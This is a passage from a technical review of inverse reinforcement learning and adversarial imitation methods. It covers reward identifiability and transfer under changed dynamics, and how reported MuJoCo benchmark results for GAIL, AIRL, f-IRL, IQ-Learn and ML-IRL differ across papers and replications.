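Correlation can also underrate a good reward. Potential shaping can change the reward of every step without changing which policy is best, so a shaped reward may correlate poorly with the true one and still train the right policy. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proposes STARC metrics, a family of distances that avoid this problem by removing the shaping, rescaling both rewards to the same size and measuring the remaining difference. In the standard version, the distance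 is 0 when two rewards rank all policies identically and 1 when they are opposites. Skalse and Abate prove that a small distance is necessary and sufficient for a low worst-case loss from optimising one reward in place of the other.

### Training a new policy from scratch

GAIL's reward should fail this test, because its ideal discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere once the learner's occupancy measure equals the expert's.

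In 2020, Ni and colleagues tested the methods that output a reward. They learned each reward from one expert trajectory, trained a new SAC policy on that reward to convergence, and scored the policy on the true reward. The table gives the policy's return as a share of the expert's. MaxEnt IRL here means maximum-likelihood IRL with a state-only reward.

| Reward from | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
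|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-IRL, average of three divergences | 0.93 | 0.88 | 1.02 | 0.82 |
| MaxEnt IRL | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| AIRL | not tested | not tested | −0.03 | not tested |

These are good results, and on Ant the new policies beat the 0.74 average of the policies trained alongside the reward. But f-IRL has no clear advantage over MaxEnt IRL, so the choice of divergence seems to matter less than having a stationary reward.

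AIRL may instead have failed because Ni and colleagues learned its reward with SAC in place of the original optimiser, TRPO. Their AIRL imitated so badly that they skipped three of the four retraining tests. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes poor reward recovery to the reinforcement learning algorithm rather than AIRL's design. It recommends PPO for learning the reward, because PPO trains only on data from the current policy, and SAC for training the new policy afterwards.

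A learned reward can also help with a different task. Ni and colleagues started a point agent in one corner of a square room, with a reward of 1 in the opposite corner and decoy rewards of 0.1 in the other two. SAC alone always ended up at a decoy. They then used f-IRL to learn a reward for covering the room evenly and added it to the task reward as potential shaping, which improved SAC's results over a wide range of settings. The rewards they extracted from GAIL's discriminator did not favour even coverage. Shaping is a cautious way to use a learned reward, because it can speed up or slow down learning but cannot change which policy is best.

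### What unlimited demonstrations leave open

A method can pass the retraining test without having found the expert's reward. Potential shaping with any function Φ of the state changes every policy's return from a given starting state by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the expert behaves the same with or without it. More demonstrations give a better estimate of the expert's policy, but they contain no information about Φ.

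Skalse and Abate also allow the reward to depend on the next state, which creates another ambiguity. Suppose a hard push makes a walking robot land on its left or right foot with equal probability. Adding 1,000 to the reward for each left landing and subtracting 1,000 for each right landing leaves every expected return unchanged. They prove that potential shaping and this kind of redistribution across next states are the only sources of ambiguity for a maximum-entropy expert.

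Neither matters while the environment stays the same, because every reward that fits the expert's policy ranks all policies in the same order. But if the expert always acts optimally, its behaviour identifies the best policies but usually not the order of the rest, since it never shows which mistakes are worse.

### Changing the dynamics

The ambiguity becomes harmful when someone reuses the reward with different dynamics or a different discount factor. If a new floor makes the robot land on its left foot 51% of the time, the redistributed reward adds an average of 20 for every hard push. If the learned reward includes shaping for γ = 0.995 and the new policy is trained with γ = 0.99, each arrival in a state with a Φ of 10,000 adds an extra 50.

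Skalse and Abate prove that these hidden terms can be large enough to make the learned reward as wrong as possible in the new environment, however small the change. This is a worst case over all rewards that fit the data, and a method that limits the size or form of its rewards can do better. Fu and colleagues limited the form by making AIRL's reward depend only on the state.

The first test of AIRL's learned reward, in 2017, used random problems with 16 states and 4 actions, where the true reward was 1 for any action in one particular state. The state-only version recovered that reward and gave the best policy under new dynamics. The version whose reward also depended on the action learned a shaped reward, and its policy was only slightly better than random. In the maze whose gap moves from left to right, only state-only AIRL reached the goal consistently.

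Restricting the reward to depend only on the state can make imitation worse. On HalfCheetah, AIRL's return was 1,840 with an action-dependent reward and 892 with a state-only one. On Ant, the return fell much less, from 1,239 to 1,089.

In their hardest test, Fu and colleagues took demonstrations from a healthy four-legged Ant running forwards, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. When trained on AIRL's reward, the disabled Ant learned to turn to face forwards and crawl with its hind legs, a gait that none of the demonstrations contained. Ni and colleagues repeated the test for f-IRL and MaxEnt IRL in 2020.

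| What the disabled Ant used | Return |
|---|---|
| GAIL's policy from the healthy Ant | −29.9 |
| AIRL's reward | 130.3 |
| f-IRL's reward | 141.1 |
| MaxEnt IRL's reward | 145.5 |
| The true reward | 315.5 |

The learned rewards still encouraged forward movement after transfer, but even the best gave only 46% of the result obtained with the true reward. One likely reason is that the healthy Ant never crawled, so the reward networks had to extrapolate to unfamiliar postures.

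The table also has several problems. Ni and colleagues took the GAIL and AIRL figures from Fu and colleagues, and could not reproduce the AIRL figure. They also seem to have copied GAIL's score from the wrong column, since Fu and colleagues list −29.9 for the maze and −58.8 for the Ant. The 315.5 matches Fu and colleagues' figure for TRPO, whereas the f-IRL and MaxEnt IRL policies used SAC, so part of the shortfall could come from the optimiser. The GAIL score is for a transferred policy, so it doesn't directly measure the quality of GAIL's reward.

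In an appendix, Ni and colleagues report a return of 232.5 for f-IRL, 74% of the return obtained with the true reward. This is the best single run with up to 50 demonstrations, and the table compares it with the other methods' unchanged figures, including a five-run average for AIRL. This result shows that f-IRL can sometimes do much better than 141.1, but not that it reliably outperforms MaxEnt IRL.

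Later work has tested learned rewards under changed dynamics more systematically. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (2024) perturbs the physics of five MuJoCo tasks in several ways and trains new policies on rewards from AIRL, MaxEnt IRL and GAIL's discriminator. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives theoretical conditions under which one expert's demonstrations are enough for the reward to transfer when the dynamics change slightly. For arbitrary changes, it relies on experts under at least two different dynamics.

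### Demonstrations under varied dynamics

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, from November 2026, studies how to choose those dynamics when demonstrations are expensive. Its method collects each new demonstration in the environment expected to reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still most uncertain. In one experiment, demonstrations could come from ten sets of dynamics for a problem with 20 states and 5 actions. The table gives the largest loss of return on 1,000 unseen sets of dynamics after 100 demonstrations, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs.

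| Method | Training dynamics all very different | Training dynamics unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| IRL, choosing the dynamics actively | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| IRL, taking the ten dynamics in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| RIME, one policy imitating experts under varied dynamics | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Behaviour cloning, one set of dynamics | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL, one set of dynamics | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL, one set of dynamics | 26.62 | 96.06 |

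When the demonstrations came from a single environment, the IRL reward transferred worse than a cloned policy. This contradicts the usual argument that a reward transfers better because it describes the goal and not the movements. The reward did better than the cloned policy only when the demonstrations came from varied environments. GAIL did worst. The researchers trained a new policy on its reward for each environment, so this result is evidence against the reward.

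In a second experiment, the method often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The expert then wandered at random, which showed that all the reachable squares were equally valuable. The method needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as taking the mazes in turn did with 100.

The paper's bound for a target environment outside the training set has one part that shrinks with more demonstrations and one that stays fixed. The fixed part depends on how large the reward can be and on how much the target environment relies on aspects of the reward that none of the training environments reveals. All the experiments use small, finite problems and rewards that are weighted sums of known features, so they don't show whether the approach scales to a task like Ant.

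Garg and colleagues do not claim this kind of transfer for IQ-Learn, whose reward depends on the dynamics. They suggest training a separate reward model from the finished Q-function.

### Reading an expert's goals from the reward

Learning what a person values, rather than just imitating them, requires a correct account of how their values lead to actions.

Maximum-entropy IRL makes specific assumptions about how the expert's behavior depends on its reward, and Skalse and Abate show how sensitive the result is to them. The method can have the wrong entropy weight and still rank policies correctly. But if it assumes a slightly wrong discount factor or slightly wrong dynamics, the learned reward may be almost unrelated to the true one. This is troubling because researchers often choose the discount factor by convention.

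MuJoCo benchmarks largely hide this problem. Ni and colleagues trained their experts with SAC and an entropy weight of 0.2, then used the same SAC settings inside f-IRL, so the assumed model of the expert was almost exactly right. People differ from that model in known ways. Skalse and Abate cite evidence that people discount the future hyperbolically, so their preference between two rewards can reverse as both get closer, and that they give losses more weight than gains.

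Learning the model of behaviour along with the reward does not solve the problem in general. A perfectly rational agent with reward r behaves the same as an agent that has reward −r and always takes the action that is worst by that reward, so behaviour alone cannot distinguish them. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that preferring the simplest joint explanation does not rule out such degenerate answers.

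The practical outlook is somewhat better than these worst cases. Skalse and Abate also report 2021 experiments by Chan and colleagues, in which wrong models of human behaviour caused large errors in the inferred reward, but these shrank as the models improved. Skalse and Abate still advise caution in using IRL to learn what people want, and recommend combining it with other sources of information.

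The tests above are also harder to run with a human expert. Garg, Ni and Fu and their colleagues could all score their results against a true reward that they had hidden from the learner, but nobody has such a reward for a person. The remaining test is to change the environment, use the learned reward to predict what the person will do there, and compare the prediction with what they do.

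## What the methods' own papers report on MuJoCo

Researchers usually compare imitation methods by the true return of the trained policy. Many published comparisons come from papers that introduce a new method, and the researchers proposing it choose the demonstrations, run the competing methods themselves and decide how much to tune them. Checking a method's results in papers that propose a different method is therefore useful.

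Ho and Ermon introduced GAIL in 2016, Ni and colleagues introduced f-IRL in 2020, and Garg and colleagues introduced IQ-Learn in 2021. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested their single-loop version of maximum-likelihood IRL (ML-IRL).

| | GAIL, 2016 | f-IRL, 2020 | IQ-Learn, 2021 | ML-IRL, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4 to 25 (Humanoid: 80 to 240) | 1, 4 or 16 | 1 or 10 | 1 |
| State-action pairs kept from each | about 50 | all | all | all |
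| Policies trained per score | apparently 1 | 3 | "multiple" | 3 |
| Policy optimiser | TRPO | SAC | SAC | SAC |
| Input to the learned reward | state and action | state | state and action | state and action |

The next table gives each method's return as a share of the expert's, using the results in the method's own paper for the smallest data set tested there. The f-IRL column is for forward KL.

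| Task | GAIL, 2016 | f-IRL, 2020 | IQ-Learn, 2021 | ML-IRL, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1.01 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.01 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Walker2d | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Ant | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Humanoid | 1.07 | not tested | 0.98 | not tested |

Every method does well in its own paper, but the scores in the columns aren't a fair ranking because the experts, data and amount of interaction with the environment all differ. For example, GAIL's scores on the first four tasks come from only about 200 state-action pairs, a fifth of one complete 1,000-step demonstration, but GAIL also trained for 25 million environment steps on each task.

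### How much the scores vary between runs

Ho and Ermon averaged each locomotion score over 50 episodes. They mention training seven policies per task only for Reacher and three classic control problems. The spreads they give for the locomotion tasks therefore seem to show how much one policy's score varies between episodes, not how much scores vary between training runs.

Their cloning results on Walker2d suggest that scores could vary widely between runs. The cloned policy scored 32 from 4 demonstrations, 5,947 from 11, 1,264 from 18 and 1,599 from 25. More demonstrations should not cut the score by roughly three quarters, so chance in training probably explains much of the drop.

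GAIL also had one clear failure in 2016, on Reacher. With 4 demonstrations, it averaged −67, worse than a random policy's −43. Cloning scored −11 and the expert −4. Adding a small entropy term raised GAIL's score to −32, still well below cloning's.

Ni and colleagues trained only three policies per score, so f-IRL's largest advantage over its strongest competitor, maximum-entropy IRL, may be due to one bad run. That advantage was on Ant with one demonstration, where f-IRL with forward KL returned 4,860 with a spread of 303, while maximum-entropy IRL returned 3,179 with a spread of 2,721. A spread that large would fit two runs near 5,100 and one that failed outright. f-IRL with reverse KL has the same pattern, returning 3,707 with a spread of 2,278. With 16 demonstrations, the forward-KL version returned 4,971 and maximum-entropy IRL 4,785.

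In the IQ-Learn paper, Garg and colleagues report spreads for the comparison with ten demonstrations but not with one. IQ-Learn's spreads are between 15 and 85 points on the five tasks, and are the smallest of any learner on all but Humanoid. GAIL's spreads reach 1,002 points on HalfCheetah.

ML-IRL's margins in the 2025 results are small given only three seeds. It beat the next-best method by 31 points on HalfCheetah, 48 on Walker2d and 66 on Ant, and the spread of its HalfCheetah scores was 250. On Hopper it scored 3,263, below the 3,546 listed for IQ-Learn.

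### What the expert and the inputs contribute

Matching the expert on Humanoid was a much smaller achievement in 2021 than in 2016. Ho and Ermon's 2016 expert averaged 9,575, while Garg and colleagues' 2021 expert averaged 5,313. If the reward was the same as in the current version of the environment, standing still for a full episode earned about 5,000, so the 2021 expert gained only a few hundred points beyond that. IQ-Learn scored 5,227, so it learned to stay upright for whole episodes, which no other method in that table managed, but this score is weak evidence that it can copy a humanoid running.

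f-IRL uses only the expert's states, whereas IQ-Learn normally uses the actions as well. When Garg and colleagues withheld the actions, IQ-Learn's return on Hopper from one demonstration fell from 3,546 to 2,507, which is 71% of the expert's return. f-IRL reached 93% of its expert's return in its own paper. IQ-Learn's lead on Hopper therefore seems to depend on the expert's actions, although the two percentages come from different experts and different code. With ten demonstrations, IQ-Learn without actions reached 3,465.

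### GAIL and IQ-Learn in later papers

In 2022, Zeng and colleagues ran GAIL, f-IRL and IQ-Learn alongside an earlier version of ML-IRL, with six seeds per score. Several of them also worked on the 2025 paper. The table compares the returns in these two papers with those in the 2021 IQ-Learn paper, all from one demonstration. "Copied" marks a score taken from the 2021 paper.

| Task | GAIL, 2021 | GAIL, 2022 | GAIL, 2025 | IQ-Learn, 2021 | IQ-Learn, 2022 | IQ-Learn, 2025 |
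|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,253 | 2,816 | 2,758 | 3,546 | 2,981 | copied |
| HalfCheetah | 3,080 | 3,302 | 3,255 | 5,077 | 4,176 | 5,043 |
| Walker2d | 4,014 | 1,113 | 1,023 | 5,134 | 3,961 | copied |
| Ant | 2,299 | 1,154 | 1,108 | 4,363 | copied | copied |
| Humanoid | 233 | 3,016 | not tested | 5,227 | copied | not tested |

GAIL's reported return on Walker2d is almost four times as high in the 2021 paper as in the 2025 paper. The experts' scores don't explain the gap, since they were similar at 5,275 and 5,344. Random seeds are also an unlikely explanation, because the spread was only 144 in 2022 and 82 in 2025. The most likely cause is the implementation, since Garg and colleagues took GAIL from the stable-baselines library in 2021, while the 2022 and 2025 papers both took it from a public code base called rl_swiss. The 2022 and 2025 results agree closely, but they are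 hardly independent confirmation because the two papers share this code and some authors.

Ni and colleagues had already used rl_swiss for their adversarial baseline, a reverse-KL method related to GAIL, and found the baseline extremely sensitive to its settings. It needed normalised observations on Ant, Hopper and Walker2d, but worked on HalfCheetah only without them. Even after tuning, it reached only 49% of the expert's return on Walker2d.

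On Ant the difference is smaller in points but matters more. An Ant that stands still for 1,000 steps collects up to 1,000 points for staying up, so a learner could get about as much as GAIL's 1,108 in 2025 without walking. A score of 2,299 requires some forward movement.

Most of the disagreement disappears with more demonstrations. With ten, GAIL returned 4,417 on Walker2d in the 2021 results and 3,789 in the 2022 results. On Ant, it returned 3,997 and 4,234. With a single demonstration, GAIL is probably so close to the point of failure that small differences in code determine whether it fails.

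The exception is Humanoid, where GAIL scored 372 from ten demonstrations in 2021 and 3,204 in 2022. Li, Zhou and Zhang's rerun in October 2025 gave 1,614 from 64 trajectories. GAIL's original score of 10,201 came after 75 million environment steps. Zeng and colleagues recorded their scores after 1 million steps on Hopper and 2 million on the other tasks, so on every locomotion task they trained GAIL for less than a tenth as many steps as Ho and Ermon did. Their scores are a reasonable test of how fast a method learns, but they don't show how well GAIL can eventually perform.

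### The IQ-Learn scores that later authors could not match

Zeng and colleagues found IQ-Learn's training unstable. On Ant and Humanoid, where it did badly and they could not match the published results, they printed the published scores with an asterisk. On the other three tasks, their runs scored 16% to 23% below the 2021 figures. *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space (2022)* describes the same instability in nearly the same words, so it probably describes the same runs rather than a second failed replication.

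By 2025, the tasks with copied scores had changed. Zhang and colleagues write that they could not replicate IQ-Learn on HalfCheetah and used the original result, but the asterisks in their table are on Hopper, Walker2d and Ant. The scores support the table, since those three equal the 2021 scores to the decimal, while the HalfCheetah score is 5,043.26 against an original 5,076.6. So three of the four IQ-Learn scores in the 2025 comparison come from the original paper. Two of them replace the scores of 2,981 on Hopper and 3,961 on Walker2d that members of the same team had measured in 2022.

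Copying the published score makes IQ-Learn look worse on Ant, even though the practice seems generous to it. IQ-Learn scored 4,363, which was 93% of the 4,700 scored by the expert it imitated. The 2025 table lists the same 4,363 beside an expert that scored 5,926, so IQ-Learn appears to reach only 74% of expert performance. f-IRL, at 4,854, then appears to beat IQ-Learn by almost 500 points, although the two methods imitated different experts.

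Both later papers suggest that IQ-Learn was unstable because its soft Q-function was inaccurate, but the settings may also have been responsible. Zhang and colleagues report that the SAC networks in their baselines had 64 units per layer and a learning rate of 0.003. Garg and colleagues used 256 units, with a learning rate of 0.0003 for the Q-function and, for complex tasks, 0.00003 for the actor. If Zhang and colleagues applied their general settings to IQ-Learn, its actor's learning rate was 100 times the one Garg and colleagues recommended for complex tasks. That could easily destabilise training, so the failed replication may show that IQ-Learn is sensitive to its settings without showing that the original scores were wrong.

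IQ-Learn also did badly in a test its designers had not run. Zeng and colleagues took rewards learned from one demonstration by a healthy Ant and used them to train new policies for an Ant with two disabled legs. The return was −1 with IQ-Learn's reward, 156 with f-IRL's, 188 with that of the state-only version of ML-IRL, and 320 with the true reward. This fits Garg and colleagues' warning that IQ-Learn's reward depends on the dynamics. Zeng and colleagues also reuse the 2017 figure of 130.3 for AIRL, as Ni and colleagues had done.

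### Two different HalfCheetah experts

Ni and colleagues' HalfCheetah expert averaged 12,427, compared with 5,098 for the expert in the 2021, 2022 and 2025 papers. The reward is forward speed minus a torque cost, so Ni and colleagues' expert ran more than twice as fast, and imitating it is in effect a different task.

This is odd because the 2022 and 2025 papers both state that they took their expert data from the public f-IRL code. Their expert scores for Hopper, Walker2d and Ant match those in the f-IRL paper to two decimal places, but their HalfCheetah score matches the one in the IQ-Learn paper, which is given to one decimal place.

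The later papers almost certainly used demonstrations from a slower HalfCheetah expert, perhaps because someone had replaced the file or because the data came from IQ-Learn's collection. A copying error in the expert's score alone would not explain why f-IRL's return was also lower. All three versions of f-IRL returned more than 11,400 when trained on the faster expert. In 2025, f-IRL returned 4,650, which is 91% of the slower expert's return but only 37% of the faster one's. Zeng and colleagues also list average returns of 5,073 and 5,043 for their sets of five and ten HalfCheetah demonstrations.

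The f-IRL results look consistent when divided by the expert's return, at 0.94 and 0.91, but these ratios hide the change of task. The raw returns would wrongly suggest that f-IRL became less than half as effective between 2020 and 2025.

### AIRL's collapse

In its original 2017 experiments, AIRL performed about as well as GAIL. With TRPO and 50 demonstrations, over five runs, AIRL's return was 1,840 on HalfCheetah, compared with 1,643 for GAIL, and 1,239 on Ant, compared with 1,359 for GAIL. The experts scored 1,811 on HalfCheetah and 1,538 on Ant.

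Three years later, Ni and colleagues got 1% of the expert's return from AIRL on Hopper, 19% on HalfCheetah and essentially nothing on Walker2d and Ant. The 2022 and 2025 papers left AIRL out of their main tables because it did badly however much it was tuned.

The number of demonstrations doesn't explain AIRL's poor results, since it did no better with 16 than with one. Ni and colleagues also made the reward depend only on the state, but in 2017 that restriction had barely lowered AIRL's score on Ant, so it can't explain a score of zero there. The most likely remaining cause is the switch from TRPO to SAC, discussed earlier, so the results are mostly evidence against this way of running AIRL rather than against the method in general.

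The 19% on HalfCheetah is also better than it looks, because it equals 2,367 points, more than the expert scored in AIRL's own paper. The two versions of the task may differ, but the comparison shows how much a percentage depends on the expert whose score counts as 100%.

### Cloning from one demonstration

In three of these papers, behaviour cloning from one demonstration scores almost nothing on Hopper. Ni and colleagues report 0.00 of the expert's return, and the 2022 and 2025 papers both report about 20 points, compared with 14 for a random policy. Zhang and colleagues take this as confirmation that supervised learning fails when data are limited.

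But in the ValueDICE re-examination, behavioural cloning needed only a little weight decay to do well from one complete trajectory, so the near-zero scores may be due to unregularised baselines. Ni and colleagues also recorded their demonstrations from a stochastic expert, whose random variation makes a single trajectory harder to clone.

With more demonstrations, the papers' results differ even more for cloning than for GAIL. Cloning from ten demonstrations returned 3,730 on Walker2d in the 2021 results and 451 in the 2022 results, although the experts were about equally good. It returned 2,701 and 343 on HalfCheetah, and 1,345 and 378 on Hopper. In the 2021 results, cloning also beat GAIL on Humanoid, by 2,057 to 372. Cloning looks useless at this scale from the 2022 paper alone, but the 2021 figures show a mediocre method that sometimes wins.

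### Which differences hold across papers

f-IRL has the most consistent record. From one demonstration it reached between 82% and 94% of the expert's return in its own paper, between 77% and 86% on the same four tasks in 2022, and between 82% and 91% in 2025. On no task did a rerun differ from the original by more than about ten percentage points. The people who reran it were proposing a competitor, so they had no reason to flatter it, though they did use its authors' code.

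When trained on one complete demonstration, GAIL also scored lower than f-IRL and IQ-Learn on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, and lower than f-IRL on Ant, in every one of these papers that made the comparison. The size of the gap is much less certain. On Walker2d, IQ-Learn's return was 28% higher than GAIL's in the 2021 results and more than three and a half times as high in the 2022 results. On Hopper, the 2022 gap between GAIL and f-IRL is about as large as the spread between seeds.

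f-IRL and maximum-likelihood methods perform similarly except on Ant. There, the 2022 version of ML-IRL whose reward depends on both state and action had a return 413 points higher than f-IRL's with one demonstration, 509 higher with five and 437 higher with ten. The state-only version had no consistent advantage. Ant penalizes torque far more than Hopper does, which may be why a reward that can depend on the action helps there.

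The results don't settle whether f-IRL or IQ-Learn performs better. f-IRL scored higher on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d in the 2022 runs, but IQ-Learn scored higher on all three in the 2025 table. On Hopper and Walker2d, the 2025 table compares a new f-IRL run with a copied IQ-Learn score. The authors ran both methods both times only on HalfCheetah, where f-IRL scored 200 points higher in 2022 and IQ-Learn scored 393 points higher in 2025.

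## Comparisons with equal tuning and large hyperparameter sweeps

Researchers usually know the hyperparameters of a method they introduce much better than those of its competitors. Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate and the size of each network, and adversarial methods have dozens. Between 2021 and 2023, three teams that were not introducing a new imitation method tested several existing ones in a single code base. None of the teams included f-IRL or IQ-Learn, so their results mainly concern GAIL, its variants and behaviour cloning.

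### Half a million training runs

In 2021, Orsini and colleagues built a program with more than 50 adjustable choices, covering most published forms of adversarial imitation, and trained over 500,000 agents with it. They used the five MuJoCo locomotion tasks and three from Adroit, a suite in which a simulated five-fingered hand opens a door, hammers a nail or turns a pen. The door and hammer tasks each had one data set from a trained policy and another from people, making ten combinations of task and data. Each combination had 11 demonstrations, from which they kept every twentieth state-action pair.

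The best value of one setting often depends on the others, so changing one at a time can mislead. Orsini and colleagues instead drew every setting at random for every agent. They used a first sweep of more than 120,000 agents to rule out clearly bad values, and drew most of their conclusions from a second sweep of more than 250,000. To judge a choice such as PPO, they reported the 95th percentile of scores among all the agents that used it. Thirteen random configurations have about an even chance of including one above that level (1 − 0.95¹³ is 49%), so the figure approximates the result of a small random search. They scored each agent on the true reward at ten points during training and averaged the results, which favours methods that learn quickly.

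Observation normalisation, which rescales each sensor reading to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, had one of the largest effects, though many papers treat it as a minor detail. It often changed the score much more than the choice of reward function or reinforcement learning algorithm did, and it helped on some tasks but hurt on others. Ni and colleagues had noticed the same thing on a smaller scale with their adversarial baseline. If a paper compares two reward functions but normalises only one method's inputs, the difference in scores could easily come from the normalisation.

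The sweep also confirmed that survival bias can be mistaken for imitation. On the five tasks with variable episode lengths, where longer episodes go with better behaviour, GAIL's always-positive reward did much better than the alternatives without absorbing states, but this advantage disappeared when they were added. Orsini and colleagues conclude that without absorbing states, much of the learning comes from this bias more than from imitating the expert.

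Spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer of the network can amplify a change in its input, was the best discriminator regulariser overall. Gradient penalties, dropout (which randomly switches off part of the network during training) and weight decay tied for a close second, although dropout and weight decay needed unusually strong settings. The best dropout rates were 50% for inputs and 75% for hidden units. Agents with the best settings and no explicit regulariser performed excellently over 30 seeds on Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Ant. Only Humanoid and the hand tasks clearly needed a regulariser.

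These results contradict the earlier claim by Blondé and colleagues that a Lipschitz limit is essential, and the sweep partly explains the disagreement. Without a regulariser, the best learning rate for the discriminator was 0.000001, between 100 and 300 times lower than the best rate for the policy's algorithm. A discriminator that learns this slowly is unlikely to memorise the demonstrations. Someone who removed the regulariser but kept an ordinary learning rate would see training fail and conclude that the regulariser was essential.

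The sweep also helps explain why AIRL collapsed in later papers. AIRL includes the learner's own action probabilities in the discriminator, and this significantly hurt performance, mainly because it worked badly with SAC, the algorithm Ni and colleagues used.

### Demonstrations from people

On the door and hammer tasks, the best choices depended on whether the demonstrations came from people or trained policies. With human data, GAIL's reward worked better than AIRL's, and discriminators worked better when given only states, although including actions usually helped with synthetic data. Smaller discriminators, lower learning rates and more regularisation also worked better with human data, which suggests that a discriminator memorises a person's quirks more easily than a trained policy's.

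People pause to think, so the same hand position can be followed by a long pause or by the next movement. The demonstrators could also stop when they considered the task finished, while the learner always had to act for exactly 200 steps. Matching the human data exactly may therefore have been impossible, and in that case the choice of divergence matters. Reverse KL, which corresponds to AIRL's reward, gives an infinite penalty for entering a state the expert never visits. The Jensen-Shannon divergence behind GAIL's reward is bounded, and Orsini and colleagues suspect that this made it less sensitive to such mismatches.

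Two tasks are too few to establish a rule about human data, especially as the 200-step limit is specific to how this data set was recorded and some of the hammer demonstrations seem to show failed attempts. But almost all the MuJoCo comparisons use synthetic experts, and the reversal is good evidence that settings tuned on them may be wrong for human demonstrations.

### One equal-budget study with two opposite results

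Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank gave every method the same number of tuning runs. The first version of their paper, from August 2021, used PPO on PyBullet tasks, with 20 tuning runs per method and five seeds for the final scores. Behaviour cloning was competitive, and generative moment matching imitation learning (GMMIL), which trains no discriminator, performed best.

GMMIL uses a kernel, a fixed formula for how similar two state-action pairs are. Its reward for a pair is the average similarity to the expert's pairs minus the average similarity to the learner's own. In the two-action problem, with a kernel that is 1 for identical actions and 0 otherwise, the reward is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 for A and −0.4 for B. The reward still changes with the policy, but GMMIL has no second network to train.

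PPO's poor performance on the two-legged walker may explain part of this ranking, but not all of it, because PPO fell short of the demonstrations only on that task. The demonstrations were also easier to match because they came from a half-trained agent.

In the 2023 version, Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank changed nearly all of the experimental setup, using SAC on four MuJoCo tasks, complete demonstrations from a strong expert, 30 tuning runs per method and ten seeds. The table gives the returns after a million environment steps, except for behavioral cloning, which used none.

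| Method | Demonstrations | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 5 | 588 | 52 | 701 | 909 |
| Cloning | 10 | 2,179 | 184 | 1,139 | 4,688 |
| Cloning | 25 | 4,698 | 5,551 | 3,272 | 4,956 |
| GAIL | 5 | 5,439 | 11,239 | 3,518 | 5,110 |
| GAIL | 25 | 5,558 | 11,392 | 3,468 | 5,056 |
| PWIL | 5 | 3,168 | 10,776 | 3,530 | 3,679 |
| PWIL | 25 | 5,040 | 10,786 | 3,418 | 3,855 |
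| AdRIL | 5 | 1,192 | 37 | 3,584 | 169 |
| AdRIL | 25 | 5,246 | 11,244 | 3,580 | 4,963 |
| GMMIL | 5 | 575 | 300 | 820 | 60 |
| GMMIL | 25 | −8 | 620 | 855 | 13 |

PWIL (primal Wasserstein imitation learning) matches each of the learner's steps to nearby demonstrated steps that it has not yet used up, and gives higher rewards for closer matches. AdRIL, which Swamy and colleagues proposed, changes SQIL's fixed rewards by giving negative rewards to steps from old policies and 0 to steps from the current one.

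GAIL needed only five demonstrations, and GMMIL went from best to nearly useless. Two other methods that derive a reward without adversarial training also failed. Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank could not find the cause despite considerable effort. They suspect that these rewards have some fundamental problem with algorithms that reuse old experience, because the original versions of all three methods had worked in an early version of their code. So the ranking of imitation methods can depend on the underlying reinforcement learning algorithm, and a result with PPO may be a poor guide to how the same method performs with SAC.

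Giving each method the same number of tuning runs doesn't make the comparison perfectly fair, either. The methods had between 7 and 18 hyperparameters each, and 30 runs explore 7 hyperparameters much more thoroughly than 18. GAIL had many options, including a choice of AIRL's or FAIRL's reward, but its search ranges drew on results from the half a million agents trained by Orsini and colleagues. GAIL therefore won partly because of years of tuning by other people. Practitioners can use that work too, so the advantage is real, but it doesn't show that GAIL's idea is better than those of less studied methods.

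The tuning also selected one configuration for all four tasks, by maximising the lowest of the four returns. This may disadvantage AdRIL and cloning, which is simple but differs considerably between tasks. With five demonstrations, the selected configuration turned off AdRIL's extra rewards, which reduces it to SQIL. AdRIL's results with five demonstrations are therefore results for SQIL, which had the best score of any method on Hopper but failed on the other three tasks.

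Cloning's scores clearly depended on the amount of data. With 25 demonstrations it reached 98% of GAIL's return on Walker2d, 94% on Hopper and 85% on Ant, but only 49% on HalfCheetah. Its poor result on Hopper with ten complete demonstrations is harder to reconcile with Li, Xu and colleagues' finding that a regularised clone needs only one demonstration. The two studies used different experts and different tuning, and either could explain the discrepancy.

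### A benchmark without falls

In *IMITATION*, Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues (2022) introduced a library of standard implementations, partly because a weak baseline can make a new method look better than it is. They benchmarked the code on modified MuJoCo tasks whose episodes never end early and whose observations always include the robot's position. One of these tasks, Swimmer, uses a snake-like robot. The table gives normalised scores from five seeds.

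| Task | GAIL | Cloning | AIRL | DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.97 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.19 |
| Hopper | 1.01 | 0.86 | 1.02 | 0.19 |
| Swimmer | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Walker2d | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 1.00 |

GAIL still came close to the expert on all five tasks when episodes had a fixed length, which rules out survival bias. On the standard Hopper, even a policy trained on a constant reward earns a fair score, so it is harder to tell how much of GAIL's return comes from imitation.

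Cloning was close behind GAIL overall but beat it on HalfCheetah, by 3,446 to 3,010. In the 2023 comparison, cloning failed on HalfCheetah with both five and ten demonstrations. One possible reason is that a slower gait is easier to copy. The expert here returned only 3,465, while GAIL's imitation of the 2023 expert returned more than 11,000.

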